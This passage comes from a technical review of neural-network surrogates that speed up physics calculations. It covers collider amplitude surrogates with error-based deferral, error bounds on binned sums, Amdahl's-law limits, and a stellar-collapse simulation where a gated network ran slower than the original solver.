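The best arrangement used two surrogates. The program first runs the version with two fewer particles. If σ is too large, it also runs a version with one fewer particle and combines the two predictions, with a threshold 1.4 times looser. It calculates the exact amplitude only if the combined σ is still too large. The speed-up was 6.5 for the first process and about 20 for the second. The formula implies that the deferral fractions were below 15% and 5%.

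Stricter tolerances reduced the speed-ups, to about 3 and 7 when only one event in 100,000 could be wrong by more than 3%. A network that predicted the amplitude directly, without a physical approximation, was by far the fastest to run but gave only a small speed-up. Its predictions and error estimates were worse, so more events needed the exact calculation.

The network's σ was usually too large, especially where the prediction was very accurate, though it still tended to rise with the error. Overestimating every error by the same factor would do no harm, because the search for U would compensate for it, as with the climate model's error network. Uneven overestimates slow event generation because they defer events that the surrogate would have predicted well.

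The pessimism does not extend to the largest errors. At the threshold chosen for the first process, about 7% of events were wrong by more than 1%, and about 4 in 100,000 by more than 5%. If the errors were Gaussian with the same one-in-a-thousand rate beyond 3%, roughly a quarter of events would be wrong by more than 1%, and fewer than one in ten million by more than 5%. Most errors were therefore smaller than a Gaussian distribution would predict, but errors above 5% were hundreds of times more common.

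### From single events to sums

Physicists rarely care about one event. They measure quantities such as the number of collisions in which the Z boson has a certain momentum, and the prediction is a sum of weights over the events in that range, or bin. How the errors add up depends on whether they are related. If they are uncorrelated, Beccatini and colleagues show that the relative error of the sum obeys

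δO/O ≤ m/√N_eff, with N_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here O is the sum, m is the largest relative error of any event in the bin, and N_eff is the number of equally weighted events that would carry the same statistical information. If all the errors have the same sign, they cannot cancel, and the bound becomes

δO/O ≤ m

With 10,000 events of equal weight and errors of at most 1%, the first bound is 0.01% and the second is 1%. Adding events lowers only the first bound. The relative error of the sum cannot exceed the largest relative error of any single event.

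To see which case applies, the team plotted overestimates and underestimates separately for the events that passed the threshold. The two curves were nearly identical, which suggests that errors mostly cancel. But this check covers the whole sample, and errors that cancel overall can still share a sign within each bin. The small networks that Bahl and colleagues studied erred in opposite directions for small and large amplitudes. Comparing overestimates and underestimates within each bin would be a stronger test.

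The value of σ at each event doesn't indicate whether two events' errors are related. Beccatini and colleagues recommend ensembles or Bayesian networks for estimating that relationship. Each ensemble member can compute the whole sum, as in the drag calculations for cars.

### The high-energy tail

The bounds depend on the largest error, m, but the tolerance τ limits only the fraction of events with errors above 3%. In a sample of a million events, τ = 0.001 allows 1,000 such errors. A bin at very high energy might hold only 100 events, and all of them could have errors above 3% without exceeding the tolerance. This is again the difference between marginal and conditional coverage, and it matters because physicists often look for new particles in rare high-energy events.

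Training data are sparse in the high-mass tail. Dubey and colleagues trained networks with the heteroscedastic loss on collisions that produce a Z boson and one gluon, then measured the coverage of nominal 68% bands at different total masses. Below about 200 GeV, the bands always contained the true amplitude. Above about 400 GeV they increasingly missed it, and above 600 GeV coverage fell below 50% in parts of the range. Most events were at low mass, where the bands were too wide, so ordinary conformal prediction corrected the average coverage by narrowing every band, which made coverage in the tail worse.

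The FALCON method calculates 100 extra exact amplitudes in each of ten mass windows. It finds a conformal factor for each window, interpolates between them, and fits one overall factor on 5,000 further events to restore the guarantee on average coverage. Coverage then stayed close to 68% across the mass range, with fluctuations of around 10 percentage points near 800 GeV. The guarantee still applies only to the average, and coverage remained uneven at high masses for some scattering angles.

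The surrogate's typical relative error in this simple process was about 0.001%, so bands that are too narrow would do little harm under a 3% tolerance. Errors are hundreds of times larger for the processes with four extra particles, and if σ were too small in the tail there, bad predictions would pass the threshold. Multiplying σ by a factor like FALCON's before applying the threshold would send more of those predictions to the exact calculation.

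Experiments also change the mix of events on purpose. Herrmann and colleagues describe how generators overproduce rare events to get enough statistics in the tail, then correct the event weights. This bias makes events with a Z boson and six jets (sprays of particles from quarks or gluons) about as common as those with one jet, when they would otherwise be 185 times rarer. A tolerance measured on events in their natural proportions would not hold for such a sample, so U would need to be set again on the biased mix.

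Another remedy is to improve the surrogate where it is weak. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* describes surrogates for the production of two Higgs bosons. When the training energies were spread evenly, almost all of the largest errors were below the energy needed to make a pair of top quarks, where the amplitude drops and the training data were thin. The learned σ correctly rose there. Replacing 10,000 of the 80,000 training events with low-energy ones improved the accuracy in that region by almost a factor of 100. The paper also proposes drawing extra training events near those with large errors, but this would not help in a part of the tail where the first sample had no events.

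### Correcting every accepted event

An older method keeps the exact amplitude in the loop and needs no error estimate. Danziger, Janßen and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Monte Carlo event generation*, split rejection sampling into two steps. The program first calculates a weight v with the surrogate and keeps the event with probability v/v_max. Only for the survivors does it calculate the exact weight w, and it keeps each of them with probability (w/v)/r_max, where r_max is the largest value of w/v. The overall probability is

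(v/v_max) × (w/v)/r_max = w/(v_max · r_max)

The surrogate's weight v cancels, so the final sample has the correct proportions however inaccurate the surrogate is. A poor surrogate increases r_max, which wastes time. In practice, programs set the two maxima somewhat lower and give the few events that exceed them a weight above 1 to compensate.

Danziger and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to ten. In *Unweighting multijet event generation using factorisation-aware neural networks* (2023), Janßen, Maître and colleagues reported speed-ups of 16 to 350 for single processes, using surrogates that build in the same kind of physical approximation as Beccatini's. Herrmann and colleagues then tested the method on a realistic mixture with up to six jets. They cut the total generation time by more than a factor of ten, even though they compared against a faster conventional generator, which leaves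 less to gain. Beccatini's speed-ups of 6.5 and 20 are measured on amplitude time only and exclude training, so the overall gain would be smaller wherever other steps take a noticeable share of the time.

Thresholding and the two-step method also differ in how many exact amplitudes they need. Suppose the ordinary method keeps one event in a thousand, the deferral fraction is 4%, and half the survivors of the first step pass the second. Thresholding every trial event then takes 40 exact amplitudes per finished event, and the two-step method takes two. Thresholding needs fewer only if the generator keeps more than about one trial in 50. Thresholding has the advantage in calculations that use every trial event, such as estimating the total rate of a process.

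For loop amplitudes, even one exact evaluation per event may take too long. At one minute per evaluation, a million events would take almost two years on one processor. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* therefore aims to use the surrogate alone during event generation, with calibrated uncertainties in place of the correction. Slow evaluation also limits the training data. The two-loop dataset for Higgs pairs contained only 6,320 events, compared with 80,000 for the one-loop version, and any events used to test σ must come from the same set.

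For cases in between, the program could combine the methods by running the first step with the surrogate and calculating the exact amplitude only for survivors whose σ is above the threshold. With the numbers above and the same 4% deferral among survivors, this would take 0.08 exact amplitudes per finished event. The result would no longer be exact, because events below the threshold would keep the surrogate's errors, and the sample would again be only as reliable as σ is in each bin.

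## A stellar-collapse simulation that switching made slower

In a simulation of a collapsing star, the surrogate's output becomes part of its next input thousands of times in a row, which doesn't happen in collider event generation. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, from August 2026, Thümmler and Kuroda replaced one calculation in such a simulation with a network and added a switch that returned doubtful cells to the original solver. The switch stopped the simulation from crashing, but it returned nearly every cell, so the simulation ran slower than it had without the network.

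### Neutrinos and matter, cell by cell

When a massive star exhausts its fuel, its core collapses until it is about as dense as an atomic nucleus, then rebounds, an event called the bounce. The collapse produces vast numbers of neutrinos, light particles that usually pass through matter. In the dense core they exchange energy and momentum with the gas, and this exchange can drive the star's explosion. Laiu, Endeve and Chu (2021) explain in *A DG-IMEX method for two-moment neutrino transport* that the processes involved run on very different timescales. A simulation therefore has to solve a set of nonlinear equations for the neutrinos and gas together at every time step.

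In the code that Thümmler and Kuroda used, each grid cell stores the gas's density, temperature, energy, momentum and electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron). It also stores 240 numbers for the neutrinos, which are the energy and three momentum components for each of three kinds of neutrino in each of 20 energy bands. At every step, a Newton iteration, which improves a guess until the equations balance, takes these numbers and returns updated ones. It uses no data from neighbouring cells or earlier steps, so a network can replace it directly. One call takes 0.34 milliseconds, longer than a call to any other physics routine in the code.

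The network was trained on 2.74 million solver calls logged during the simulated collapse of a star 9.6 times as massive as the Sun. Its R² for the electron fraction was 0.98 on held-out calls, but it crashed the running simulation within two steps.

The cause was the network's error in the energy of the gas. In 59% of solver calls this energy does not change, to machine precision, and it never changes by more than 0.03%. The network's errors were thousands of times larger than the typical change. Because the code calculates the density from the energy and momentum, a 5% error in energy made the density fall a hundredfold. Thümmler and Kuroda avoided this by having the network predict the entropy and electron fraction, from which the code's own formulas give the energy. The simulation then lasted 102 of the 53,203 steps it needs to reach the bounce.

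### Drift away from the training data

The remaining failure was slower. Thümmler and Kuroda measured the distance from states in the network-driven simulation to their five nearest neighbours in the solver's data. It was 73 times the normal distance between the solver's own states. The entropy reached 62, while its maximum in the solver's data was 7.8.

The surrogate's own earlier errors cause this distribution shift. *Accelerating high-order energy-stable discontinuous Galerkin solver using auto-differentiation and neural networks* (2025) describes the same problem in a fluid simulation, where the network trains on states from an accurate solver and then has to run without that solver.

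Errors build up quickly here because they tend to have the same sign. Before the bounce, the average signed error in the electron fraction was about a third of the average absolute error. After 10,000 steps, random errors of size 1 add up to about 100, while a constant bias of 0.3 adds up to 3,000. Early in the collapse, the true electron fraction stays near 0.443, but the network lowered it to 0.384, which reduced the pressure and made the core contract too fast.

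The bias was similar on data from six other stars, and neither a larger network nor more varied training data removed it. Thümmler and Kuroda argue that adding noise during training, as Heuer's team did for the storm-cloud network, mainly reduces random errors, which are the smaller part of the problem.

The usual test scores did not predict which networks would last. Across fourteen networks, larger one-step errors went with longer survival (rank correlation 0.73), but only because networks trained on a few cells differed from those trained on the whole star. After allowing for that difference, the correlation was −0.04. Survival can even depend on rounding. Two implementations of the same network, with the same weights, differed by less than one part in a thousand trillion per call, yet one ran for over 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293.

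### Amdahl's law

Even a perfect network could have saved little time. Suppose one calculation takes a fraction f of a program's running time, and a replacement does it s times as fast. The rest of the program still takes 1 − f, so the whole program speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law. However fast the replacement, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

The simulation runs on several processors, each handling one shell of the star, and each step takes as long as the slowest processor. On that processor, the neutrino–matter solve took 16.9% of the time after the bounce, so a faster solve could speed up the simulation by a factor of at most 1/0.831, or about 1.20. The limit was 1.14 before the bounce, when the solve took 11.9% of the time, and 1.21 during the bounce, when the equations are hardest.

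The solve takes longer per call than any other physics routine, but moving the gas and exchanging data between processors also take a large part of each step. Thümmler and Kuroda expected a ceiling of about 2.7 because they treated the time per call as if it were a share of the running time.

After the bounce, they timed a smaller network that was 5.8 times faster per cell than the solver. Amdahl's law predicts an overall speed-up of 1.16, but the time per step fell only from 0.318 to 0.296 seconds, a speed-up of 1.07. They count this as a tie because it lies within the variation between runs. Part of the shortfall arises because, once the slowest processor speeds up, a different one limits the speed of the code. They estimate that sharing the work more evenly between processors would speed up the code by a factor of 1.13 to 1.40 without any network.

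### The time that switching takes

Thümmler and Kuroda placed a gate in front of the network. For each cell it computes the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how unusual the input x is compared with the training inputs:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. With one input, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, D also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) is consistent with that correlation and has D = 2.1, while (2, −2) goes against it and has D = 8.9. If D exceeds a threshold, the solver handles the cell.

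Let the solver's time for one cell be 1. The gate takes g in every cell. A fraction d of cells then goes to the solver, and the others go to the network, which takes r per cell. The average time per cell is therefore g + d + (1 − d)r. Since the solve originally took a fraction f of the running time, the speed-up is

S = 1 / (1 − f[1 − (g + d + (1 − d)r)])

Switching breaks even when the average time per cell is 1. Solving g + d + (1 − d)r = 1 for d gives

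d = (1 − g − r)/(1 − r)

The share f has dropped out. It affects how much switching gains or loses, but not whether it gains.

The measured values g = 0.391 and r = 0.17 give a break-even deferral fraction of 0.439/0.83, or 53%, but the gate typically deferred 96.8% of cells. The average time per cell was therefore 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17 = 1.364. With f = 0.119, the speed-up is 1/(1 + 0.119 × 0.364) = 0.96, a slowdown of about 4%. Using the value of f after the bounce gives a speed-up of 0.94.

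A faster gate raises the break-even fraction.

| Gate | Time g, relative to the solver | Break-even deferral |
|---|---|---|
| As used in the simulation | 0.391 | 53% |
| With compiler optimisation | 0.153 | 82% |
| Ignoring correlations between inputs | 0.016 | 98% |

The last version would give (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same distance, 2.8. An earlier benchmark of the full gate outside the simulation gave g = 0.031, which would have put break-even at 96%. Compiler settings caused most of the difference.

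With 98% of cells deferred, even a gate that took no time would give a speed-up of only about 1.002. With the gate as used, deferring just 1% of cells would give a speed-up of 1.05. Unlike this network, the radiation emulator in Krasnopolsky's climate model replaced the largest part of the physics calculation and deferred less than 0.6% of grid points.

### Why the gate deferred almost everything

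The Mahalanobis distance, like the σ of the FLARE force field, measures how unfamiliar an input is, and it does not depend on the network's weights or errors. A better network can therefore reduce deferral only by keeping the simulation closer to the training data. Thümmler and Kuroda compared two networks for the outer part of the star, one that typically survived 326 steps and one that typically survived 82. The gate deferred 98.1% of cells for the better network and 99.7% for the other.

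They conclude that the drift sets the deferral fraction. The gate may also reject many ordinary states that differ slightly from the training data. The fraction was lowest during start-up, when the network had had little time to push the simulation off course, and it was already 77% then. Counting the cells the gate flags in a solver-only run would help separate the two explanations.

A better detector did not solve the problem. Thümmler and Kuroda also tried ensemble disagreement, which distinguished drifted states from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the distance. The simulation lasted 1,365 steps instead of 1,038, but the gate still deferred 94% of cells. AUROC does not measure how many states have drifted, and even a perfect detector would defer 95% of cells if 95% had drifted.

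An ensemble of five networks at r = 0.17 would also take 85% of the solver's time in every cell. Even if the networks' average served as the answer, switching would save time only if the deferral fraction were below 15%.

The distance was good at finding large errors but not small ones. Its AUROC was 0.996 for detecting steps with an error above 0.03, but 0.66 when the limit was 0.001. Small errors matter because the bias makes them add up. An error of 0.001 that repeats in the same direction reaches 0.03 after thirty steps. The gate therefore catches the errors that would crash the simulation immediately but misses many of those that accumulate.

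### A run that never crashed and was still wrong

To see how the small errors affect the simulation, Thümmler and Kuroda ran it twice from the same state before the bounce. One run used only the solver, and the other used the gate, which sent 0.12% of cells to the network and the rest to the solver. Neither run crashed in 6,000 steps.

The density at the centre of the star agreed to within 0.2% for about the first 600 steps. After that, the gated run's density fell behind by about 3.7 percentage points every thousand steps and ended 19.9% too low. The solver calls did not undo the error already in the state. In one tracked cell, the electron fraction and entropy shifted slightly in the first 25 steps and then stayed at that offset. A small constant offset in the pressure could plausibly produce this steady drift in density.

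The simulation stops only when a value leaves the range of its physical tables or a wave would travel faster than light, so a density 20% too low goes undetected. Only a comparison with the solver's own run reveals the error, as with the wrong hop rate in Tynes's silicon simulation. The evidence is a single pair of runs covering only the period before the bounce.

Another experiment after the bounce was more extreme. The network handled the matter at every step, and the solver updated the neutrinos every 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps. Only the run that called the solver at every step crashed. The other three finished, but with central densities at least a hundred million times too low. Checking only whether the runs finished would have made calling the solver less often look like an improvement.

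### Retraining on the states the network visits

The solver can calculate the right answer for any state, including those that only a faulty network would produce. Dataset aggregation, a technique from imitation learning, relies on this. Thümmler and Kuroda ran the simulation with the network, saved the states it visited, ran the solver on them, and added the results to the training data. They then retrained the network and repeated the process.

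This helped before the bounce, though not steadily. The run length was 102 steps at first, then 150, 116, 286 and 163 after each of four rounds. Keeping the best network from each round and giving recent states more weight raised it to 557. Running the solver for one step in every 50 gave no further improvement, because the error had already spread through the whole state by the time the solver ran.

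They also added a training penalty that limits how much the network's output changes with the values it feeds back to itself. One network trained with both methods lasted 2,625 steps. Five more, trained the same way from different random starting weights, lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, with a median of 1,086, so the first result was probably luck. The median run got about 2% of the way to the bounce.

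After the bounce, the same retraining made all five networks fail sooner, cutting their average survival from 64 steps to 6. The saved states came from short runs that were already failing. Thümmler and Kuroda explain that retraining on these states improved the network's answers for them but made it less accurate near the real trajectory.

FLARE also retrains on states from its own simulation, but it calls DFT before large errors build up. Here, the solver received the network's states only after the simulation had crashed.

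Other work tries to train networks for the closed loop from the start. Shu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sounding the Black Box*, train networks inside a running simulator, using only forward runs, because a network that is accurate over one step need not be accurate over many. *An actively trained neural operator for near-explicit atmospheric chemistry* (2026) suggests choosing new training cases from the states that a network visits during a run. Training over several steps gave mixed results in the stellar collapse. After the bounce, one version lasted 65 steps instead of 31, but the failure moved from the dense core to the outer layers, which its training data did not include.

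### Solvers that dominate the running time

Thümmler and Kuroda used one code, one star and one computer set-up for all their timings and simulation runs. Amdahl's law applies to every program, but the share f varies widely. *thornado+Flash-X* (2026) describes another supernova code, in which the coupling between neutrinos and matter is the most computationally demanding part of the algorithm.

*A Hybrid Neural Network Emulator for M1 Neutrino Reaction Rates* (Qiu, Radice and colleagues, 2026) describes a more favourable case, in simulations of colliding neutron stars. Calculating how readily matter emits and absorbs neutrinos took 70% of the computing time in the timed routines. Qiu and colleagues replaced the slowest integrals with a network and left the rest to the original code. This made the calculation 8.7 times faster and the whole simulation 2.16 times faster, without a gate.

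The errors also did not grow out of control. In a run that continued for 36 milliseconds after the stars merged, the total neutrino brightness typically differed from the reference run by 3.7%. The ejected mass was 9% higher, and its average electron fraction was 0.336 instead of 0.348. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors average out, but with only one run of each kind, some of the differences could come from turbulence after the merger.

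Two features of the merger network probably made the closed loop safer. Its inputs depend on only three independent quantities (density, temperature and electron fraction), so snapshots from an earlier simulation and 42,000 extra grid points could cover nearly all the states that occur. The collapse network receives about 250 inputs, far too many to cover this way. The merger network also predicts rates, and ordinary code still solves for the new state. An error in a rate changes how fast the gas and neutrinos approach balance and slightly shifts the balance point, whereas errors in the state itself accumulate from step to step. *ANCHOR* found a similar advantage for surrogates that predict rates of change. The test was mild, however, because the earlier simulation used the same set-up.

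Thümmler and Kuroda found no published case in which replacing a calculation that took a minor share of the running time had measurably sped up a whole simulation. *Physics Constrained Neural Collision Operators for Variable Hard Sphere Surrogates* (2026) reports one, for argon flowing past a cylinder at ten times the speed of sound. Calculating how colliding atoms scatter took 25% to 30% of the running time, and using a neural network instead cut the total from 8 hours to 6.25. The network only fills a table of scattering angles that the simulation then looks up, so it never receives its own output. The table is built only once, so a longer simulation would gain proportionally less.

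In simulations of burning fuel, chemistry typically takes 70% to 90% of the computing time, according to *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The table shows how the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises with the share.

| Calculation replaced | Share of running time | Highest possible speed-up | Measured speed-up of the simulation |
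|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino–matter solve, stellar collapse | 17% | 1.20 | 1.07 ungated (a tie) |
| Atomic scattering, argon flow | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 | 1.28 |
| Neutrino reaction rates, merging neutron stars | 70% | 3.4 | 2.16 |
| Chemistry, combustion | 70–90% | 3.3–10 | Varies between codes |

The networks themselves can then become the slowest part. Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, simulate rocket engines with networks for both the chemistry and the properties of the fluid. Even after they made the networks 3 to 11 times faster, running them took 65% to 87% of the computation on three supercomputers. An earlier version of the code was 5 to 13 times faster than four conventional codes on a standard hydrogen flame, though the codes ran on different machines. A network can also require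 extra computation. *Accelerating Kinetic Fokker-Planck Simulations via a GPU-Native Deep Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) reports a smaller speed-up than Amdahl's law suggests and attributes the difference to the simpler averages over particles that the code still has to compute for the network. Computing these averages took about a fifth of the new running time.

Nuclear burning in stars is the closest comparison that includes a switch. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Astrophysical Nuclear Reacting Flows*, 2025) replaced the solver for reactions among 13 kinds of nuclei with a neural network. Without a switch, the network caused oscillations where the reactions were near equilibrium, so they returned every cell hotter than 6.5 billion kelvin to the solver. Checking a temperature takes almost no time, so g is close to zero. The network handled 88% of the work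 in a one-dimensional test and 76% in a two-dimensional one, and the reaction calculation ran about 2.6 times faster.

They drew the temperatures, densities and compositions in their training data at random from wide ranges and followed each combination for a short time, rather than taking the data from one simulation. The data therefore included more of the states that the network's own errors could produce. But the two tests lasted only about 200 and 400 steps. The gated stellar collapse kept its central density within 0.2% for 600 steps before the drift became visible, so tests this short might not reveal the same problem.
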